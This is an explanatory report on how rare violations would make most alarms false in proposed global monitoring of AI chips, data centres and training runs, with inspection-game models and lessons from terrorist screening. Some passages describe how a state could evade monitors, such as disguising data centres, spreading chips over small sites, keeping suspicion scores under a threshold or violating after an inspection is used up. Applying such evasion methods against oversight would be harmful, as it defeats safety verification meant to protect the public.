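# Base rates and false alarms in global monitoring for dangerous AI development

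## What would be monitored, and why rare violations produce mostly false alarms

Under global monitoring for dangerous AI development, states or an international body acting for them would watch the chips, buildings, computing jobs and people behind advanced AI to catch violations. A violation is any AI development that the rules forbid, such as an undeclared training run above a set size. No treaty sets up such monitoring today. Several research groups have proposed it in detail, mostly because they think very capable AI could cause catastrophes as grave as human extinction, and because a government is unlikely to restrain its own developers unless it can check on its rivals.

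Violations would be rare if the rule is at all effective, but every week companies do lawful things that look much like them, such as training permitted models, renting out chips and building data centres. A detector that seldom errs on any single case can therefore still raise alarms that are nearly all false.

### Training, inference and why computing is the usual handle

Current AI models consist of up to trillions of numbers, whose values determine how the models behave. Training builds or changes a model. Computers run the model on examples or practice tasks, measure how far its outputs fall short, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat this a vast number of times. Inference is the running of a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips can do both, which makes monitoring harder because most of the proposed rules restrict training and leave inference largely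 alone. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the size of a training run as a proxy for the risk a system poses, but add that agreements may later have to cover inference too.

Most proposals start from computing power, though rules could also target ideas, data or skilled people, and some do. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, counts computing among the most promising points for verification because advanced systems cannot do without it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that frontier work takes thousands of them. Few factories can make such chips, so a monitor can track them from the factory onward. Scher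 and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find and can increasingly train one model together over a network.

### What the proposals would watch

The strictest of the main proposals is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check whether they are training models or only running them. The coalition would also question researchers to enforce a ban on certain lines of research. Under Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended in July 2026, the same two countries would control the supply of new chips and trace the old ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they would also move nearly all of them into data centres that each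 side's auditors may inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The narrower proposal in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) is that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports and look for hidden uses.

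Parts of this monitoring already exist, usually for other purposes. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, has a tracking tool that covers 100,000 of them, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article also cites an estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which would usually be enough to show that a chip has left the country but not which building it is in. The US Energy Information Administration proposed in November 2026 an annual survey of data centres of one megawatt or more and their power use, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey is meant for energy statistics, but a treaty monitor would want much the same list.

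Inside a known data centre, the monitor has to work out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside measurements such as power readings can reliably distinguish training from inference when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise one as the other, although temporary access to the code would help. Monitoring would also cover customers and researchers. Cloud companies largely have the information to tell how much computing a customer has used and whether the job was large-scale training, and under Plan A chip makers would sell only to licensed buyers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to contribute to the work they want to forbid.

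Baker and colleagues divide monitoring into two tasks. A monitor must confirm that the computing operators have declared is what they say it is, and that no undeclared computing exists on a scale that would allow a violation. Most computing would fall under the first task. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the case for Plan A, say that about 99% of AI-relevant computing sits in large, declarable data centres.

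The number of chip clusters to be monitored will probably grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. A monitor guarding against the same ability must therefore watch smaller clusters every year, and after three years must watch clusters 1/27 of the original size. Small clusters are more common than large ones and nearly all of their owners are innocent, so each extension of the search adds far more lawful than forbidden activity.

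### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose one of 10,000 data centres is carrying out a forbidden training run, and a monitor tests each site once during the year. The test flags 99% of violators but also wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites.

In this example, the monitored unit is a site, and each site is assessed separately. The unit could also be a chip, a customer or a five-minute power reading. The base rate, π, is the share of all monitored units that are real violations, here 1 in 10,000. The detection rate, s, is the share of real violations that the detector flags, here 99%. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of innocent units that it flags, here 1% of innocent sites a year. The table gives the expected results, rounded to whole sites, with the general expression beside each number.

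| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1 true alarm: πs | 100 false alarms: (1 − π)f | 101 |
| No alarm | 0 missed violations: π(1 − s) | 9,899 correctly left alone: (1 − π)(1 − f) | 9,899 |
| Total | 1 | 9,999 | 10,000 |

So about 101 alarms go off, and 100 of them are false. Precision, the share of alarms that flag real violations, is about 1%.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Violations make up a share π of all units and the detector flags a share s of them, so true alarms make up πs of everything tested. Innocent units make up 1 − π and the detector flags a share f of those, which gives (1 − π)f. Precision is the true alarms divided by all the alarms:

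precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1 in 10,000 sites is in violation (π = 0.0001), and monitoring flags 99% of violating sites (s = 0.99) and 1% of compliant ones (f = 0.01). Among a million sites, that would produce on average 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.98% of alarms would be true (the precision).

Suppose engineers raise the detection rate, s, from 99% to 100%, so that the detector catches every violator. There are still 100 false alarms, and precision rises only from 0.98% to 0.99%. If they instead leave s alone and cut the false-alarm rate, f, tenfold to 0.1%, there are ten false alarms to one true one, and precision rises to 9%. A further tenfold cut, to one innocent site in 10,000, raises it to about 50%. Cutting f has more effect because f applies to 9,999 sites, while s applies to only one. As a rule of thumb, an alarm is more likely right than wrong only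 if the false-alarm rate is lower than the base rate multiplied by the detection rate, which is very hard to achieve when violations are very rare. Improving the detection rate therefore does almost nothing to make an alarm more credible, though it still matters a great deal because a missed violation may be the catastrophe that the rule exists to prevent.

There is a second way to write the formula that is easier to use in one's head. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so before any test the odds that a given site is the violator are 1 to 9,999. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives

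odds after an alarm = π / (1 − π) × s / f

The first factor is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a violator is to produce a piece of evidence than an innocent unit is. In the example, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1/9,999 gives odds of 1 to 101, again a precision of 0.98%.

The odds form works for any kind of evidence, including satellite pictures and employee tips as well as alarms. If a certain pattern of power use is ten times as common among violators as among innocent sites, it moves the odds from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 1,000, and the site is still almost certainly innocent. Moving from 1 in 10,000 to even odds takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 10,000. Two pieces of evidence can reach that together because their likelihood ratios multiply, but only if their errors are independent.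 Two detectors that both rely on power readings will tend to flag the same unusual but lawful sites, so the second adds little. Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent, meaning that each could verify compliance by itself if fully built. That does not establish that the layers' errors on innocent sites would be independent, which is required for multiplying their likelihood ratios.

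### Why "99% accurate" settles little

In the example, the detector flags 99% of violations, but a flagged site has only a 1% chance of being in violation. Many people would put that chance at 99%. This mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, confuses the chance of an alarm given a violation with the chance of a violation given an alarm, and ignores how rare violations are.

The word "accurate" can also mislead, because it often refers to the share of all verdicts that are correct. A detector that never raises an alarm gives the correct verdict on 9,999 of the 10,000 sites. That makes it 99.99% accurate, which is higher than the detector in the example, even though it misses the only violation.

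Test conditions can mislead in a similar way. Developers often test a detector on equal numbers of forbidden and permitted jobs, because a realistic sample would contain hardly any forbidden ones. At that base rate of one half, the detector in the example has a precision of 99%. With the same s and f, its precision falls to 50% when 1 unit in 100 is a violation and to 9% when 1 in 1,000 is. At 1 in a million, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real.

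Nobody knows the base rate of secret AI projects. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that any of the 10,000 sites is in violation, and never more than one, the expected base rate drops to 1 in 100,000 and precision to about 0.1%. Monitoring may also lower the base rate by deterring violations, which would make a larger share of its alarms false. A run of false alarms is therefore poor evidence of whether the system works, because it could occur if the system deterred every violation or if it missed every one.

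### The alarm threshold

Most detectors score how suspicious a unit looks and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen value, called the alarm threshold. A threshold could avoid all errors only if every violator scored higher than every innocent unit. Usually the scores overlap, because some lawful jobs look odd and some violators look ordinary, so choosing a threshold means trading false alarms against missed violations.

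An idealised case shows the terms of the trade. Assume that innocent sites' scores follow a bell curve, that violators' scores follow another of the same width centred higher up, and that the distance between the two is just enough to allow 99% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. Moving the threshold, and changing nothing else about the detector, then gives these results for one violator among 10,000 sites tested once a year:

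| False-alarm rate, per innocent site per year | False alarms a year | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 94% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 82% | 45% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 65% | 87% |

Going from the first row to the fourth removes 499 false alarms and raises the chance of missing the violator from about 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 5. The right setting depends on how much harm a miss would do and how much a false alarm would do. A vendor who quotes the detection rate from one row and the false-alarm rate from another is describing a combination that no single setting achieves. Real performance is also likely to be worse than the table shows. Real scores often have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so the last tenfold cuts in false alarms tend to reduce detection more than they do in the table. And a violator who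 can guess the threshold will arrange the work to score below it, which lowers the detection rate without changing innocent sites' scores.

### Low precision in a first filter

A detector with a precision of 1% is still worth having for many uses. If one of 10,000 sites is a violator, the test narrows the search to about 101 sites, with a 99% probability that the violator is among them. Inspectors who picked 101 sites at random would have about a 1% chance of including it. If a second, independent check of the same quality follows, roughly one false alarm remains alongside the true one, so confirming results in stages can make up for much of a single test's imprecision.

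A site that raises no alarm becomes less likely to be a violator. Silence is 99 times less likely from a violator than from an innocent site (1% against 99%), so the odds against a violation at any silent site rise from about 10,000 to 1 to about 990,000 to 1. This reassurance depends almost entirely on the detection rate, s, which had little effect on precision. If a determined state can hide well enough to bring s down to 50%, silence only halves the odds of a violation, and the filter discards the violator half the time while the monitor believes it has narrowed the search.

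The harm done by the 100 false alarms depends on the response each one triggers. If the response is a request for job records that the operator can answer in an afternoon, a monitor might accept 100 mistaken requests a year to find one forbidden training run. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a project. If a coalition took these steps based only on the initial alarm, it would act against an innocent party about 100 times for each time it acted against a violator.

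## Defining a violation and counting what must be searched

The wording of the rule affects both the numerator and the denominator of the base rate. It determines which training runs are violations and how small a site can be and still host one, and therefore how many sites a monitor has to consider. The monitor has to consider only a few hundred data centres if no other sites could exceed the limit, but tens of thousands of data centres and possibly millions of other buildings if a roomful of chips is enough.

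### The limits in four proposals

Most rules of this kind would limit the total number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that four gave a figure: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a "pause button" on AI computing, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

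| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Hardware that triggers a licence or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 10^22 operations | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 operations | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^17 operations a second (about 100 H100s) |
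| Aguirre | 10^27 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^18 operations a second (about 1,000 H100s) |

The computing limits in these bans differ by a factor of a thousand. A company that trains a model with 10^26 operations would break the first two rules but, with a licence, could comply with the other two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, dates the first such model to February 2025 and projects about 30 notable ones by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Every new one would violate the stricter bans, but most would be lawful under the looser bans and a likely source of false alarms.

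Monitoring thresholds create a milder kind of violation. A university that fails to register a cluster of 16 H100s might break the strictest rule, but those chips would need about five years to reach the banned 10^24 operations, assuming a reasonable 40% of peak speed. Such lapses could be common. Counting them as violations raises the base rate and the monitor's precision without bringing it closer to finding a dangerous project, so a claim about precision means little unless the reader knows what counted as a violation.

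### Sites, look-alikes and chips

If a violator wants to finish within a year and runs its chips at the same 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 80 H100s, and the number needed rises in proportion to the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten put power use at about one kilowatt per H100. To turn each limit into a number of places to search, the table combines these figures with estimates of the number of data centres worldwide from *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023).

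| Operations in the run | H100s needed | Power | Data centres of about that size or larger | Base rate if one is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 80 MW | 110–225 (above 100 MW) | 1 in 110 to 1 in 225 |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 8 MW | 335–1,325 (above 10 MW) | 1 in 335 to 1 in 1,325 |
| 10^25 | 800 | 0.8 MW | 1,325–30,000 (above 1 MW) | 1 in 1,325 to 1 in 30,000 |
| 10^24 | 80 | 0.08 MW | 10,000–30,000 (above 0.1 MW) | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30,000 |

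The range above 1 MW is wide because Pilz and Heim made no estimate for that size, so Koopmanschap and Barten could only place the count between those for larger and smaller sites. The other ranges are 70% confidence intervals. Pilz and Heim relied on public data, mainly about smaller companies and shared facilities in the United States and Europe, and warned that their findings may not apply to China. They thought only a small fraction of the large sites held much AI hardware.

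The counts date from 2023, and the industry has grown a great deal since. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) covers the large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2024, and reports that their number had doubled in five years. This suggests that the number of sites above 10 MW is now near or above the top of the 2023 range, although Synergy did not count all such sites. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) lists more than 350 campuses above 100 MW that developers have announced since early 2021, though some may never open.

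Counts of AI sites are less complete. By November 2026 Epoch AI had documented 96 large AI data centres, from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems but estimates that it captures only 10–20% of the world's total. These newer sources all concentrate on large installations, so the lower rows of the table are still based on the 2023 work.

If an operator disguises a data centre as a warehouse, the table's population no longer includes it, and the monitor has to consider warehouses too. At 10 MW, the candidates include smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137. At 1 MW, they include hospitals, hotels and cold stores. At around 0.1 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the United States alone has millions of comparable commercial customers. Their source is a 2018 survey that counts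 buildings by size but does not record how steadily they draw power, so the number that resemble a small data centre could be much lower.

If these figures are right, a single hidden site would be one of about 1,000 candidates at a 10 MW threshold, one of 30,000 among all data centres above 0.1 MW, and one of several million if the search also included ordinary customers. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites would raise about 10 false alarms in the first search, 300 in the second, and 30,000 in a search of three million customers.

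A monitor could instead count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A violator with 8,000 of them holds about 1 in 2,500, and one with 80 holds about 1 in 250,000. Sales records already link 15.7 million chips to the company that owns them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If the violator's chips are all among those, the base rates there rise to about 1 in 125 and 1 in 12,500. Good records therefore raise the base rate among the chips that still need searching, without a better detector. This improvement disappears if the violator is using chips with a known owner for a forbidden purpose.

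### Setting a base rate before anyone has broken the rule

No ban is in force, so there are no past violations to count. Past cheating on other treaties is a poor substitute, because few treaties resemble this one and the record contains only the cheating that somebody discovered. The closest case with good numbers is the smuggling of AI chips to China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

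Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways and combined the results. The first method takes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or missing, then scales up that total to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). The first gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000, which are close given how wide both ranges are.

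The weak point in this estimate is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end), based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any correction for false allegations, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 375,000 if 80% of smuggling comes to light, and 3 million if only 10% does. Any base rate estimated from known offences has this problem, because the calculation needs a detection rate, which can't be measured without knowing the total number of offences. Smuggling may also be a poor predictor of secret training, since smugglers want to resell chips at a profit, whereas a government running a secret project would have different motives and far better means of hiding it.

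For the Plan A scenario, the AI Futures Project estimated how much computing China could hide without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence, assuming that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries acted competently. Its 80% interval was 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing. The 1.5% that Astral Codex Ten gives for untraced chips is therefore pessimistic, since it is just above the top of that interval. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million, or 0.25%.

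Plan A calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the plan can tolerate one. That estimate depends on the project having few chips and learning little from research elsewhere. If its researchers could rediscover restricted methods, the project would need less time. The team disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan and still describes its uncertainty as substantial.

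These percentages describe what a government could hide if it tried. The base rate also depends on how likely it is to try and on how the project arranges its chips. At one kilowatt each, 500,000 H100s in one place would draw 500 MW, and only four of the AI data centres on Epoch AI's list exceeded that in November 2026. Spread over 500 sites of 1 MW, the same project would account for 1 in 60 data centres even if there were 30,000 in total. Each small site would be much harder to recognise, but the monitor would have 500 chances to find one. If a search had only a 1% chance of finding any given site, it would find at least one of them 99% of the time, provided the chances were independent. They might not be, because a disguise that works at one site would probably work at the others.

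Given such gaps, it makes sense to ask experts for a range and carry both ends through the calculation. If they put the chance that a forbidden run is hidden at one of 1,000 large sites between 5% and 50%, the expected base rate is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate then has a precision between about 0.5% and 5%. Inspections that find nothing narrow the range slowly. If inspectors choose sites at random, would recognise any violation, and find none in n visits, they can be 95% confident that the base rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, 300 clean visits are enough to rule out a base rate above 1 in 100. Ruling out a base rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 visits, which matches the upper estimate for the number of data centres in the world.

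### Cheaper violations and more possible violators

Even a good estimate will soon be out of date. If computing needs keep falling to a third each year, the limit has to come down a hundredfold in a little over four years, from 8,000 H100s to 80 in the table above. At about $25,000 per chip, the manufacturers' price in two of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, the hardware for a violation would cost $200 million at first and $2 million after that drop. Many more organisations can afford the second sum, so the number of violations may grow along with the number of innocent sites. It is unclear which would grow faster, so the base rate could rise or fall. Astral Codex Ten expects that a deal between countries that distrust each other will become impossible to enforce once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system.

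### A two-player inspection game

The base rate also depends on the monitor's behaviour, because a would-be violator considers the risk of an inspection. Game theorists model this decision, and *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces their models to work by Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963 on arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Suppose that each year a monitor decides whether to inspect a site, and the operator, without knowing the decision, chooses whether to violate the rule. An inspection always exposes a violation in time to stop it. The monitor loses 1 when it inspects and 100 when it misses a violation. The operator gains 20 from a missed violation and loses 80 from a caught one.

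| | Operator complies | Operator violates |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor inspects | monitor −1, operator 0 | monitor −1, operator −80 |
| Monitor does not inspect | monitor 0, operator 0 | monitor −100, operator +20 |

Neither side can settle on a single choice. If the monitor always inspects, the operator complies and the inspections waste money, but if the monitor then stops, the operator violates. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing. Let p be the chance of an inspection and q the chance of a violation. The operator is indifferent between complying and violating when 20(1 − p) − 80p = 0, so p is 20%. The monitor is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when an inspection costs as much as the harm it would prevent on average, or 1 = 100q, so q is 1%. *A quantum extension to inspection game*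 (2015) solves the same game, played between an employer and a worker, before adding its quantum version.

The 1% base rate depends only on the monitor's costs. Raising the operator's penalty from 80 to 180 leaves the base rate unchanged, and the monitor inspects half as often. Cutting the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.1 lowers the base rate to 0.1%. For a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a missed violation must be 10,000 times as costly to the monitor as an inspection, which is plausible if the violation could end in catastrophe.

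The monitor does better if it can commit in advance to a random inspection schedule. At an inspection rate slightly above 20%, the operator expects to lose by violating and always complies. The base rate falls to zero, and the monitor's average cost per site falls from 1 to about 0.2 a year. But the monitor has to keep paying for inspections that never find anything, and a legislature may be tempted to cut them.

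It also has to hide how many inspections remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits facing an operator who can count them. With one visit to use in four quarters, and a penalty equal to the gain from a successful violation, the inspector should visit in the first quarter with probability 1/5. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second quarter, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the last. Even if the inspector commits to this schedule, the operator complies only until the visit, then can violate safely for the rest of the year.

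Inspection errors force the monitor to inspect more often to deter violations. Let s be the chance that an inspection exposes a violation and f the chance that inspecting an innocent operator leads to the same penalty. In the example, the operator complies only if p(100s − 80f) is at least 20. With s at 50% and no false penalties, the monitor must inspect 40% of the time. If f is 10%, it must inspect about 48% of the time, because an operator who complies can still be penalized.

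The stakes could be much larger than in this example. A government that expected a secret AI project to give it lasting military superiority might value success at 720 instead of 20. With a penalty of 80, the monitor would have to inspect 90% of the time, and stationing inspectors at the site permanently would be simpler. Either approach works only at sites the monitor knows about. At an undeclared site, the chance of an inspection can be no higher than the chance that the monitor finds the site.

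## What mass screening for terrorists achieved

Governments have already searched very large populations for a few hidden offenders. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies collected phone records in bulk and watched airline passengers for signs of hostile intent, and EU states later began screening flight bookings. Auditors, an oversight board and a court examined the results, but none could count the terrorists a programme had missed.

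### Bulk phone records in the United States

Until 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' calls, which showed which numbers were in contact and when, but not what anyone said. A single order to AT&T or Verizon could cover more than 100 million people, according to *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, by the US watchdog group POGO. Analysts started from a "seed", a number they had reason to link to terrorism, and looked up its contacts, then the contacts' contacts. Originally they went one step further. They did not search the records for suspicious patterns.

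The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme with access to classified information and reported in January 2014. It could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had concretely changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also found no case in which they had directly helped to discover a previously unknown plot. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack. The board recommended ending the programme, though two members dissented. Defenders also valued the records for showing that a foreign plot had no contacts inside the country, a benefit that arrest counts don't measure.

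Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those within two steps of an approved target. The NSA still received records on 19,372,544 phone numbers from late May to the end of 2018, a year with 11 new targets, according to POGO, which cites government figures. Some of those records may have come from earlier targets.

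This second programme cost about $100 million over four years. In a statement accompanying PCLOB's 2020 report, board members noted that the programme had produced only 15 intelligence reports, and that the FBI had received unique information from the call records only twice. They attributed part of the low yield to changes in communications technology.

The records added little because investigators could usually get the same information in other ways. This was a bigger weakness than false alarms. A treaty monitor considering a new layer of surveillance would likewise need to ask how often it would reveal something that satellites, sales records and informants had not.

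### Behaviour detection at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) instead judged passengers one by one. Under a programme called SPOT, officers watched people in security queues, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Officers spoke to and searched passengers who scored above a threshold, and referred those who passed a second threshold to the police. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, evaluated SPOT several times. The table combines its counts from 2010 and 2013.

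| Period | Sent for extra screening | Referred to police | Arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2004 to August 2008, all SPOT airports | 151,943 | 14,104 | 1,083 |
| Fiscal years 2011 and 2012, 49 airports | about 61,000 | about 8,700 | 365 |

Officers flagged roughly 1 in 13,000 of the 2 billion or so passengers who boarded at SPOT airports in the first period. Of the 1,083 people arrested, 427 were in the country illegally, 209 had outstanding warrants and 166 carried fraudulent documents. GAO reported in May 2010 that TSA officials had not identified a direct link to terrorism in any of these cases. GAO also found that 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports at least 23 times between them. Some were flying abroad to join or train with terrorist groups, so they may have had little reason to look nervous at the checkpoint. GAO suggested studying airport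 video to learn whether such people show the listed behaviours.

By 2013 TSA had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers and had spent some $900 million on the programme since 2007, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013). Very little of that money went on following up false alarms. An average referral took 13 minutes, so 61,000 referrals over two years took about 13,000 hours. Fewer than ten full-time officers could have handled them, even working in pairs. Payroll was about 79% of the budget, and nearly all of it paid for watching people whom the officers never flagged.

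More basically, nobody had shown that the behaviours indicated anything. GAO reviewed four meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier research) covering more than 400 studies of lie detection. Human observers relying on behaviour were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the errors fall equally on liars and truth-tellers, that is a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which barely changes the odds whatever the base rate. The officers also applied the criteria unevenly, with referral rates ranging from none in two years to 26 per 160 hours on duty. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO tested.

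TSA's parent department compared SPOT with random selection at 43 airports and reported in 2011 that SPOT was 4 to 52 times more likely to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure. GAO found the comparison unfair. The officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers picked for their behaviour also began the search with enough points to have crossed the first threshold, while those picked at random began with few or none, so the passengers picked for their behaviour were more likely to be referred to the police and arrested.

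The study also defined "high-risk" by outcomes such as arrests and fraudulent documents. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had already objected in a 2008 review for the Defense Department that success in finding drug smugglers or people with warrants does not show that a method finds terrorists. Even at face value, a 52-fold improvement would raise a base rate of 1 in 100 million to only about 1 in 2 million.

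The department rejected GAO's criticism, but TSA cut the programme's funding and shortened its list of indicators. TSA then cited 178 sources to support the new list. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 175 of them provided no valid evidence for the indicators they were cited for. Most were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations or screenshots of medical websites. That left 28 of the 36 indicators without valid evidence.

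TSA often did not learn whether its alarms were correct. Officials said in 2013 that 50 to 60 referrals had gone to other agencies to check for possible terrorist ties, but those agencies rarely if ever reported back. Without those results, TSA could not calculate the precision of its alarms for terrorism or learn which indicators to drop.

### The polygraph example

The best-known calculation for this kind of screening concerns the polygraph, which US agencies use to look for spies among their staff. The polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would score as more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent employee 90% of the time. The council thought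 real screening would probably do worse.

| Result | Spies, low threshold | Innocent, low threshold | Spies, high threshold | Innocent, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass the test | 2 | 8,392 | 8 | 9,951 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10 | 9,990 |

With the low threshold, the agency catches eight of the ten spies but has to investigate 1,606 people, of whom 0.5% are spies. The high threshold reduces the number of people to investigate to 41 and raises the share who are spies to about 5%, but it misses eight of the ten spies.

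Passing at the high threshold also barely lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. An agency that relaxed its other precautions for people who had passed could easily end up less secure than before. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening their employees.

### Passenger records in the European Union

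The EU's system uses flight booking data, such as itinerary, payment and baggage details. Under a 2016 directive, member states collect these passenger name records from airlines and automatically compare them with police databases and preset risk criteria. Its stated targets are terrorism and serious crime. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) describes the data as unverified information from passengers, but argues that it can reveal previously unknown associates of criminals and terrorists. The EU added €70 million to its 2017 budget to help build the national systems.

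A human must review each automated match before the authorities act on it, and most matches fail that review. The EU's Court of Justice noted that, by the Commission's own figures, five out of six people flagged automatically were wrongly identified, according to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, considers this ample proof that the method is unsuitable, but a precision of one in six is good for a first filter. That figure depends heavily on what counts as a correct match, which may be a suspected drug smuggler rather than a terrorist. Checking people against a list of named suspects is also easier than spotting an unknown plotter.

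Early figures from Austria were much worse. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by epicenter.works, reports from an official reply that Austria's passenger data office received 7,633,867 records between February and mid-May 2019 and got about 490 hits a day. Only 51 matches were confirmed. That is one for every 700 to 1,000 hits, depending on whether screening began in February or March, which the explainer leaves unclear. The gap between this and one in six is too large to be chance. The Austrian office had only just started, and the two sets of figures may define a confirmed match differently.

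The small fraction of passengers' data that reached law enforcement across the EU shows only that reviewers discard most matches. It would be much the same if the system missed nearly every terrorist who flew. The Commission nonetheless concluded from it that the system was identifying high-risk travellers without burdening honest ones, as Wahl reports in the legal journal *eucrim*.

In June 2022, in a case brought by a Belgian human rights group, the Court of Justice of the European Union let the directive stand but restricted its use to what is strictly necessary. Under the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), member states may not screen flights within the EU unless they face a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. The court also barred self-learning systems that change their own criteria, partly because a reviewer might be unable to tell why the software had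 flagged someone. It cut the storage period for ordinary passengers' data from five years to six months, which the legal commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* discusses. The court therefore accepted an automated filter that is usually wrong, as long as a person checks each match and can understand the reason for it.

### The case against searching for patterns

Critics had predicted poor results before most of these evaluations appeared. In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* (2006), the security technologist Bruce Schneier imagined software searching a trillion events a year, such as calls, emails and purchases, for ten terrorist plots. He assumed that it would wrongly flag 1% of innocent events and miss only one plot in 1,000. It would then raise about a billion false alarms for every plot it found, or 27 million a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a million would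 still leave about 2,750 a day and would make the software miss more plots.

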